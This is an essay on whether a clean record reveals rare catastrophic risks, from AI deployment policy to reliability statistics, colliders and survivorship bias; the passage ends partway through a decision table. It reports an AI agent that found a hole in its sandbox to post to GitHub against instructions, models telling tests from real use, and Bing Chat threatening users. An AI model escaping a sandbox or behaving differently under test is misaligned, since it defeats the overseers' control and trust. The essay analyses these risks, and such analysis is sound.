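# Does waiting reveal the risk of rare catastrophes?

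## The claim that waiting will reveal the danger

A rare catastrophe is an event with a low yearly probability and losses too large for anyone to repair afterwards, such as the worst pandemics and industrial accidents. Much of what people fear from such events is tail risk, the part of a risk that lies in its rarest and worst outcomes. Tail risk is hard to manage because most of the people responsible for it will never see such an outcome in their careers.

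The same difficulty arises in artificial intelligence. Some researchers think advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Others consider this unproven. Many people in AI policy and industry assume that experience with deployed systems will show who is right, and that strong action can wait until then.

### Deployment in steps

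People who make this claim advise deploying a new technology in steps, watching what happens, and tightening the rules as the dangers become clear. They argue that nobody can work out from theory alone all the ways a technology will fail, but using it reveals the failures. If each version is only a little more capable than the last, the first failures should be small. Developers can fix them before the next step, and legislators can write rules for risks that are by then clearly defined.

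OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version of this approach "iterative deployment". *How we think about safety and alignment*, its statement of principles from early 2025, explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the cognitive work a person can, to arrive as a sudden jump. On that view, developers can learn little about AGI from today's systems and should treat them with more caution than their power seems to call for. OpenAI did so with GPT-2, a language model it at first held back for fear of malicious use. It now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and argues that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In a post marking its first ten years, OpenAI called the strategy "one of our best decisions ever" and described it as the industry standard.

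Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, criticised the 2025 statement, arguing that it inclines the company to release models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI did not explicitly set that test, and it wrote elsewhere in the statement that the best time to act is before risks have fully materialised. But Brundage has a point about the default, because if learning requires release, uncertainty about safety becomes a reason to release.

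There is good evidence that use reveals problems that tests miss. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare for governments, describes an experiment with language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

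OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that supports the same conclusion. It involved an agent, an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a command line, that could work alone for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, it was told to post results only to the company's chat system, but the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model's sandbox, a sealed environment, should have blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and posted to GitHub. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole run of actions instead of judging them one at a time. In replays of the earlier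 failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI restored limited access.

People who favor waiting expect this kind of learning, and here it happened on a small scale and with little harm. Still, OpenAI could not fully undo the leak. It closed the GitHub posting quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and went on to set records with it.

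Since then OpenAI has asked for more proof before each step. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, ties the pace of development to new safeguards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before certain training runs on the company's most advanced models continue. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each threshold. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit would be or who would check compliance, as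 Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Still, the claim is now that developers should take small steps under close watch, with the means to stop, which is much narrower than "release it and see".

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the problem in a different form, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Their assessment makes no policy recommendations, so it does not resolve the dilemma.

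In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) think that many people are too comfortable choosing delay. They cite California governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and asked for an approach based on empirical evidence. They also cite Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other academics, who want risks to meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". Their third example is the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see no meaningful way to estimate the probability of catastrophe from AGI because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate.

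Casper and colleagues accept that evidence matters but argue that the available evidence is a skewed sample. Researchers study what they can measure, companies disclose what suits them, and unprecedented harms have left no data. A government that acts only on the evidence it already has will therefore systematically neglect some risks. Worse, it may delay rules that would have produced the missing information.

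They compare the debate over AI with earlier debates over tobacco and fossil fuels. They print three statements side by side, with the topic blacked out, and invite the reader to guess which one concerns AI. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that any action on smoking should wait for "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer called the scientific case on climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third statement, on AI, comes from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and others opposed the California bill.

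The comparison proves less than it seems to, because a demand for more evidence can be self-serving and still be correct. Smoking is also a poor model of a rare catastrophe. It killed large numbers of people every year, so evidence kept accumulating, and the delay arose because an industry disputed it. Early research into global warming and the ozone hole is a better model. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who write that scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and that the predictions led people to look for it.

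A serious objection to this is that rules written in ignorance miss the real danger. For example, some existing rules base developers' duties on how much computing power they used to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power while answering. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may undermine the rules' thresholds, which count only the computing power used in training.

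Casper and colleagues accept part of the objection. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner. All fifteen of their proposals are process regulation, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They answer the concern that these would burden companies by saying that the large developers have already promised to do the most demanding of them.

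Casper and colleagues pass over the drawbacks a little quickly. The harm they mention from a badly placed registration threshold is needless paperwork for some companies. But a threshold could also leave the dangerous model off the register, and officials could be reassured by a list that looks complete. That is a reason to revise thresholds often rather than to have no register. On reporting, at least, opinion has moved towards their view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, asks policymakers to set up reporting by developers that would generate evidence.

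### Two meanings of waiting

People disagree partly because "waiting" can mean two nearly opposite policies, and people defend both as prudent. A society can delay the technology until it understands the risk. OpenAI did this on a small scale with GPT-2, and again in September 2026, when, Constantin reports, it paused training and testing of its most capable models. Or a society can delay the safeguards while the technology spreads. Vetoing a safety bill without replacing it has this effect in practice.

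The two policies also yield different information. Learning by waiting means getting information that comes with time while the scale of a technology stays fixed, as when researchers devise better tests or a slow harm among existing users comes to light. Learning by doing means getting information that comes only because someone uses the technology or scales it up. OpenAI learned about its persistent agent by doing, and it would hardly have learned the same thing by further studying the earlier models, which stopped when the sandbox blocked them.

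Iterative deployment relies on learning by doing, which is risky when a danger grows with scale, because the deployment that would reveal the danger could also cause it. Holding the technology back avoids this risk but gives up both the information and the benefits, which for AI already include uses in medicine, research and education. A middle course is to expand deployment in steps, pausing after each one to study the system in use at that scale.

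Economists would consider option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more, and they have formal models of when delay is worthwhile. Here, both waiting and regulating can have results that are hard to reverse. A developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, after publishing them, and a government may find a poor rule hard to remove once it is in force.

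### Signs, and how far they should move belief

Someone who waits for evidence of danger might be waiting for a precursor, a near miss or a warning shot. A precursor is an observable event or condition that makes a later catastrophe more likely, or shows that it is more likely. A near miss is a precursor in which the harmful sequence began but stopped short of serious harm. OpenAI's agent is a fair example, since it broke out of its sandbox but did nothing worse than publish a training trick. In the AI debate, a warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people to act. Microsoft's Bing Chat, a web assistant that threatened some of its users in February 2023, might have served as one.

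A false alarm is a warning about a danger that did not exist or was far smaller than claimed. It can lead to needless restrictions and makes the next warning harder to believe. The early fears about GPT-2 look like a false alarm when its abilities are compared with those of later models. Many cases are harder to classify, because people who heed a warning may prevent the harm that would have proved it right.

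A clean record is a period of operation without the catastrophe. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues count those successes among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings. Lead time is the interval between a recognisable sign of danger and the last moment when action would still help. Without lead time, people can only use even a perfectly clear sign to explain the disaster afterwards.

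How much a sign should change someone's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sign is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the odds they gave before seeing the sign by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterward.

Suppose an official puts the chance that a new family of AI systems is dangerous at one in ten, or odds of 1 to 9. The official thinks a dangerous family has a 0.6 probability of producing a sandbox escape within a year, and a safe one 0.2. If an escape occurs, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the year passes without an escape, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so the odds fall to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%. If safe systems escaped as often as dangerous ones, the ratio would be 1, and an escape should not change the official's estimate, however alarming it looked.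 Two people can therefore disagree in good faith about what an incident means because they disagree about how often a safe system would produce one.

### Five conditions

If there is no danger, waiting does no harm and avoids needless rules. If the danger is real, waiting for evidence helps only when all of the following conditions are true.

1. The danger gives off smaller signs first. This is what OpenAI assumes when it describes progress as a continuous series of systems. Continuous growth in ability does not guarantee it, however, since a dam can carry a slowly rising load without visible trouble until it breaks.

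2. Someone sees the signs. OpenAI caught its agent because it was monitoring a small group of users. Outsiders are worse placed: the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong with Bing Chat. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, where an opposing attorney might find them. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the European Union required developers to report on the monitoring of their systems after release. China, the EU and the United States have since begun to bring in further measures, including incident reporting.

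3. People read the signs correctly. Commercial interest is one obstacle, as the tobacco case showed. AI adds another, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour under test has become weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

4. Time and the will to act remain. The best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Competition weakens the will. OpenAI says that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

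5. What people learned still applies to the later, more capable system. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms". Its persistent agent bears this out. The company had tests that drew on experience with earlier models, and those tests missed the new behaviour. The incident thus supports learning from deployment and, at the same time, shows how soon such lessons can go out of date.

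All five conditions have to hold, so modest doubts about each add up. If each had a 0.8 probability of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and people can improve some of the odds. Reporting duties make it more likely that someone sees the signs, an agreed power to pause gives people more time to respond, and smaller steps between systems make lessons from one more likely to apply to the next. People have little control over whether a given danger appears in small ways before it appears in a large one.

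## What a record without disasters can prove

Someone who waits for signs of danger may see only a clean record that grows longer every year. Statisticians can say fairly exactly how much comfort that record justifies. The amount depends on how rare the feared event is and on what counts as a separate trial.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system runs n times, that each run has the same probability p of failing, and that the runs do not affect one another. The probability of no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could plausibly be, statisticians look for the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

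(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without failure. A thousand such trials are strong evidence against any rate above 3 in 1,000, but the true rate could be anywhere below that, even zero.

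With few trials, the ceiling is very high. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times, and the exact equation gives a ceiling of 28% for that record. The record was therefore compatible with failure on more than one flight in four.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% would require observing about a hundred deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

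These figures are discouraging only when the test fleet is small and the harm is very rare. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so the equivalent record is only about 4 million miles without an injury. American drivers together cover 275 million miles in roughly an hour, so once driverless cars are common, analysts will learn their death rate quickly, but only by counting deaths that have already happened.

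### Twenty quiet years

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian reasoning starts from what people believed before the record began, and it uses the likelihood ratio to update those beliefs. Suppose an expert thinks a catastrophe has a yearly risk of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and considers the two equally likely. Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10% at the lower risk and 63% at the higher one.

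An expert thinks the annual risk of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. The probability of twenty years without a catastrophe is 0.999²⁰, or 0.98, at the lower risk and 0.99²⁰, or 0.82, at the higher risk. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.82 = 1.2, so this record only moves the expert's odds from 50:50 to about 55:45 in favor of the lower risk.

| Quiet years | Probability if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 | Probability if it is 1 in 100 | Odds in favour of the lower risk |
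|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 331 | 0.72 | 0.036 | 20 to 1 |

To reach odds of 20 to 1, the expert needs ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) quiet years, which is about 331.

Quiet years are much better evidence against large risks than against small ones. If the alternative had been a yearly risk of 1 in 10, twenty quiet years would have had a probability of only 0.12, and the odds for the lowest figure would have risen to about 8 to 1. People who expected a catastrophe almost at once should therefore change their minds after a few calm years, but those who feared a risk of 1% a year have little reason to change theirs.

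A catastrophe would change the odds much faster than quiet years do. It is ten times as likely in any given year if the annual risk is 1 in 100 as it is if the risk is 1 in 1,000, so one catastrophe would cancel the evidence from about 254 quiet years. The worst feature of learning by waiting is that the only quick evidence is the event people hoped to avoid.

### Software that must almost never fail

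Engineers ran into these limits when computers took over control of aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. The best-known safety requirement, for civil airliners, allows less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. They consider it unreasonable that the official figure excluded software faults.

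They ask what an observer with no prior view should conclude from t₀ hours of operation without failure. In their Bayesian model, the probability that the program will run for a further t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000. Engineers would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, for even odds of a billion more.

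An engineer who starts with a strong belief that the program is reliable needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini describe a team that wants even odds that its program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The team must in effect believe in those odds before testing begins.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. This is because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which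 may be worse than the old one.

At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that classical statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing, and that models of how reliability grows during debugging do not solve this problem.

Later researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) adapted it for underwater robots. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient prior and rely on plentiful data to correct it. Data without failures do little to correct it, so the result can be far too optimistic. In the conservative method,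 assessors state only what they can justify, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with those statements.

A clean record can remove the fear that a system is terrible without showing that it is extraordinarily safe. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 run in 10,000, and can say nothing else. Before any testing, the worst case consistent with this is a 10% chance that the system always fails, so the expected failure probability could be as high as 10%. After 10,000 clean runs, the worst-case figure falls to slightly above 1 in 10,000. Another 90,000 clean runs barely change it, because the assessors never justified any belief in a rate lower than 1 in 10,000.

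In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on the debate and say that their basic message still holds. They deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers now allow very long simulated tests, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that checks its results are correct. Some requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a standard a hundred times as strict as the one for a similar system 20 years earlier.

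Littlewood and Strigini want engineers to admit that confidence is limited when a system enters service, and society to decide openly whether to accept the risk. They reject the view of some engineers that putting probabilities on design faults is pointless. They also reject the view of others that certifying software without demonstrating the required rate was right all along because nobody can demonstrate it. Their position seems right, though it is uncomfortable for whoever certifies the system.

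### One failure shared by every copy

People usually know that a product is very reliable because many copies have been in use for a long time. This kind of evidence is also the best hope for learning about AI systems from their use, since they handle enormous numbers of requests. When a harm can occur independently in each use, wide use provides more evidence about it than any laboratory could. For example, if a billion conversations each have the same small, independent chance of a certain error, and none contains it, the rule of three puts that chance below about 3 in a billion.

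Copies of an AI model run on the same weights, so they share the same flaws. Suppose one flaw causes harm only when some outside condition arises, such as a new method of attack. Until then, a model with the flaw and a model without it would both produce a billion clean conversations. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the clean record should not change anyone's estimate of how likely the flaw is.

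If the triggering condition has a fixed chance of arising each year, then each year is one trial. Three years without a disaster give a 95% upper bound of 63% on the annual risk, however many conversations took place. Real flaws usually fall between this case and the one where every conversation is an independent trial, because millions of people use a system in many different ways and some of them will encounter unusual conditions. The strength of the evidence depends on how many distinct conditions the system has been exposed to. That number is much smaller than the number of uses, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

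Telephone switches with a good record can still share a fault. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the switches of the Bell system in the United States reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of lost service a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. AT&T, which ran the long-distance network, had recently loaded new software into its switches, and a fault in it made them knock one another out of service for about nine hours.

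Designers sometimes try to prevent shared failures by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. If the versions failed independently, two that each fail once in 1,000 runs would fail together only once in a million. Experiments found a benefit, but a much smaller one than independence would predict. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

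### When the record starts again

The phone outage also shows that a record may not apply after the system changes, because the earlier years of good service came from the old software. Similarly, the record of OpenAI's earlier models did not indicate that its persistent agent would escape.

Engineers often fall back on the developer's history. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has produced n successful products in n attempts. Starting from ignorance about the method, the probability that the next product will also succeed is

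(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes, the estimated probability that the next product also succeeds is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it falls short. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the new product is like the old ones. Engineers have no accepted measure of how alike two software products are.

Builders of bridges and engines are in a better position than software developers. They can make a part stronger than it needs to be, test it under loads heavier than it will ever carry, and change only a little from one design to the next. Software seldom has a single load that engineers can increase in this way. It tends to fail on combinations of events that look unremarkable beforehand.

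Failure data can also become outdated. As Zhao and colleagues note, engineers normally redesign a machine after a catastrophic failure, so the data on the failure describe a machine that no longer exists. If a product changes every few months, the record of its current version is never more than a few months long. Some evidence from earlier versions may still apply, but anyone who uses it needs a reason to think that the relevant part of the system stayed the same.

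### Events that nobody has seen yet

All these calculations concern one named kind of failure, but people also worry about kinds that nobody has thought of. Statisticians study this as the problem of the missing mass, the total probability of all outcomes that have not yet appeared in a sample.

The Good–Turing estimator, which Irving Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the share of past observations that belong to a kind seen exactly once. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 incident reports, and 30 of them describe a kind of incident that appears nowhere else in the file. The estimated chance that the next report will describe a new kind is 30/1,000, or 3%. The reasoning is that each of those 30 reports would have described a new kind if it had arrived last.

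*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator, including this one, achieves relative accuracy for every distribution. Relative accuracy means that the error is small compared with the missing mass itself. This is the right standard for rare events, since an error of 1 in 1,000 is trivial when the true value is 1 in 10 and enormous when it is 1 in a million. For any estimator, there is some distribution on which its error keeps exceeding a fixed percentage of the missing mass, with more than a fixed probability, at larger and larger sample sizes.

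Mossel and Ohannessian's proof starts with a distribution in which each outcome is half as probable as the one before. They split each later outcome into a pair, with a quarter of its probability on one member and three quarters on the other, and leave open which member gets the larger share. Suppose two such distributions differ only in how they split one outcome far out in the tail. With some probability, both produce the same sample, which contains one member of that pair and nothing further out. An estimator depends only on the sample, so it gives the same answer in both cases. But the true missing masses are in the ratio 7 to 5, so the answer is wrong for at least one of the distributions. The proof repeats this step further and further out, each time choosing the split for which the estimator is wrong.

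The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The proof guarantees only small, infrequent failures, with a size and a probability of about 1 in 10,000 each, although the authors did not try to find the largest values. The result also does not affect the ceiling from the rule of three. The authors prove a parallel theorem about the chance that the next observation will exceed the worst one so far. For independent draws from any continuous distribution, that chance is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The observer can therefore still say that the chance is less than 3 in 1,000, but cannot in general say whether it is nearer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

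To go further, the observer has to assume something about the structure of the problem. For example, if the probabilities fall by a constant factor from each outcome to the next, the observer can estimate that factor from the data and use it to calculate the missing mass. Methods that estimate accident risk from precursors, or extrapolate from a model's rare behaviours to rarer ones, also depend on structural assumptions. Such assumptions can be well founded, but the observer cannot derive them from a clean record.

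### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of extreme values falls slowly as they become more extreme. Surprisingly, Mossel and Ohannessian find that heavy tails make the missing mass easier to learn. The Good–Turing estimator relies on the kinds of outcome that appear exactly once, and a heavy-tailed sample contains many of them.

For a catastrophe, however, people need to know the size of the loss as well as the chance of something new, and heavy tails make the size very hard to learn. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Aaron Clauset (2018) studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among the larger wars, the probability of reaching a given number of battle deaths falls roughly as that number raised to the power −0.53, so reaching ten times as many deaths is about 30% as likely. With a tail this heavy, the largest war in a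 sample can account for much of the total deaths, and the average of past wars is a poor estimate of the average of future ones. The average would be infinite if the pattern had no upper limit, but in practice the size of the human population sets one.

Clauset then asked whether the relative peace since 1945 shows that large wars have become less likely. In models where the risk of war never changes, long calm periods appear quite often, and so do bursts of violence like the two world wars. The calm would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically from such fluctuations.

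Nuclear weapons, trade or international institutions may still have reduced the risk of war, and historians can study those causes directly. But we cannot yet tell from a count of quiet years whether the world has become safer or has just been lucky, even though wars between states began about every two years in the period Clauset studied. There is far less data on events with no precedent.

### Does survival itself bias the record?

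Some catastrophes would leave nobody to record them. Anyone who looks back over human history will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous that history was. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of disasters that could have ended humanity. They call the region of unobservable past disasters the anthropic shadow.

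Their simplest model has one period in which a catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, occurs with probability P. If it occurs, humanity survives with probability Q. Given that humanity exists today, the probability that the catastrophe took place is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

When P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1/11. The true probability, 0.5, is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that people should put no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly destroy humanity. They expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares when those estimates rely mainly on traces left on Earth.

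In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that there is no such bias. He agrees that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, because people are much more likely to survive in a world where eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency over a long record is a reliable guide to the true rate.

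A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose Q is again 0.1 and the record covers 11 periods with one eruption, which humanity survived. We can compare a true rate of 1/2 per period with a rate of 1/11. Among worlds in which humanity survived, exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as probable at the higher rate, which is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. But survival through all 11 periods is about 281 times as probable at the lower rate. Together, these favour the lower rate by 281 / 3.9, or about 72 to 1. Someone whose survival was not at stake would get the same ratio by comparing those two rates for heads after seeing one head in 11 coin tosses.

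The intuition behind the shadow comes from cases such as a woman fishing with a wide-meshed net. She catches only large fish, but she can learn nothing from this about small ones because they would have slipped through. Thomas replies that it depends on how she got the net. If someone had designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the wide mesh would be evidence that the pond held no small fish. Survival resembles this second case because people are more likely to be here to look if catastrophes are rare.

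Thomas also imagines Jill, an observer on Mars who could have watched the Earth perish. She knows the same history as Jack, who lives on Earth, and she should clearly treat the Earth's record as an ordinary sample. Jack knows only one thing that Jill does not, which is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about the rate of eruptions.

The weakest point in this argument is that the number of people who ever live depends on whether catastrophes happen. Suppose a person first knew only that they exist, and not who they are. Learning who they are would then favour histories with fewer people, and the chance of a catastrophe would differ from what it had seemed. Thomas answers that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on how to reason from such an odd state of ignorance, and admits that this step will remain controversial. This answer is reasonable, because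 otherwise the same worry would apply to any coin toss that affected how many people were born.

For natural risks, the practical difference between the two sides can be small. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Surviving that long would be about a million times less likely with a natural extinction rate above 1 in 14,000 a year than with a very low rate. They then test whether survivorship bias could undermine this bound. In their simplest model, it loosens the bound by less than a factor of two, because if extinction were very frequent, a species that survived to develop science would have had to do so unusually quickly, and its scientists would see only a short past. The bias becomes severe only if developing science takes a long and almost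 fixed time, which they find implausible.

Thomas thinks the correction is unnecessary even then. In making it, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take as given that humans lasted long enough to become scientists, and so leave out the evidence in that fact. Both analyses support the same reassuring bound for natural risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that they can't offer the same guarantee for dangers that early humans never faced, such as nuclear war. For a new technology, only the part of the 200,000-year record since the technology began is relevant.

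### What the Moon can prove about colliders

Physicists once looked for natural versions of their experiment because it had no record of its own. Before a heavy-ion collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Cosmic rays have caused comparable collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon still exists and stars do not turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate. Two groups of physicists used these facts to calculate upper bounds on the risk.

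In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objects mainly to the comfort people took from the bounds. One group put the probability of catastrophe during the collider's ten-year life below 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplies this bound by the six billion people then alive and gets 120 expected deaths. He argues that no government would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

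The physicists also misread their own figures. The same group said its bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but the bound allows a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. The other group said bounds as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew such remarks after Kent's criticism.

Kent stresses that a bound on the risk is not an estimate of it. If current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero, and the physicists who withdrew their remarks considered the theoretical arguments sufficient without any astronomical record. That defence may be sound, but it relies on physics rather than the clean record. For anyone who does rely on the record, Kent proposes a standard taken from British radiation policy, under which a yearly risk above 1 in a million of killing about five people would be unacceptable. Scaled up to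 the whole population, this implies a limit on yearly risk well below 10⁻¹⁵. The standard leaves out the benefits of the research, and Kent concedes that counting them might justify a looser one, though benefits could only make the risk worth taking, not negligible.

In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to bound the rate of planet-destroying catastrophes in a way that survivorship could not affect. They argued that if such catastrophes were frequent, most intelligent observers would live on planets that formed early. Because the Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, they inferred that these catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

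Kent's *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* identifies a mistake in that inference. If catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whether it formed early or late. Frequent catastrophes would reduce the number of observers on old and young planets in the same proportion, so we can't infer the rate of catastrophes from the date the Earth formed. The inference works only for a catastrophe that also prevents new planets from forming. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space itself, would do this, but an asteroid impact would not.

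Tegmark and Bostrom also put the risk of an accelerator destroying the Earth below 10⁻¹² a year. They multiplied their figure of one in a billion by one in a thousand, the ratio of accelerator risk to natural risk that they took from the Brookhaven work. Kent points out that on the most cautious assumptions, that work supports a ratio of only one in ten, which makes the bound a hundred times weaker. He says that keeping the stronger bound would require showing that the chance of the cautious assumptions being true is small compared with 10⁻¹². This is stricter than necessary, because if the one-in-a-billion figure held, a 1% chance would only about double the bound. But nobody had offered a good argument for 1% either. When a claimed risk is this small, the chance of a mistake in the argument matters more than the length of the record.

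## When delay is worth its cost

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a rare danger, but waiting can still be the right decision if people will learn enough in the meantime. Economists have studied when to wait since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. It can wait a year and still flood the valley, but once it does, it can never restore it. If people may learn during that year how much the valley is worth to them, waiting has an option value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits misses. This is true even if the government cares only about average outcomes. Henry showed that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible course too often.

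Option value is a reason to choose whichever course people can undo, which is not always the cautious one. A regulator can stop a small trial of a new medicine, but may be unable to rebuild a research field after a long ban has driven everyone out of it. Option value disappears if nobody will learn anything, or if nothing they could learn would change the decision.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and if so, having it in use in the second period costs 300. Irreversible deployment now is therefore worth

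10 + 10 − 0.1 × 300 = −10

Never deploying is worth 0. The remaining option is to wait one period and then deploy only if no danger has appeared. Let q be the chance that a danger, if real, appears during that period.

| Case | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The technology is safe and goes into use | 0.9 | 10 |
| It is dangerous, the danger appears, and nobody deploys it | 0.1 × q | 0 |
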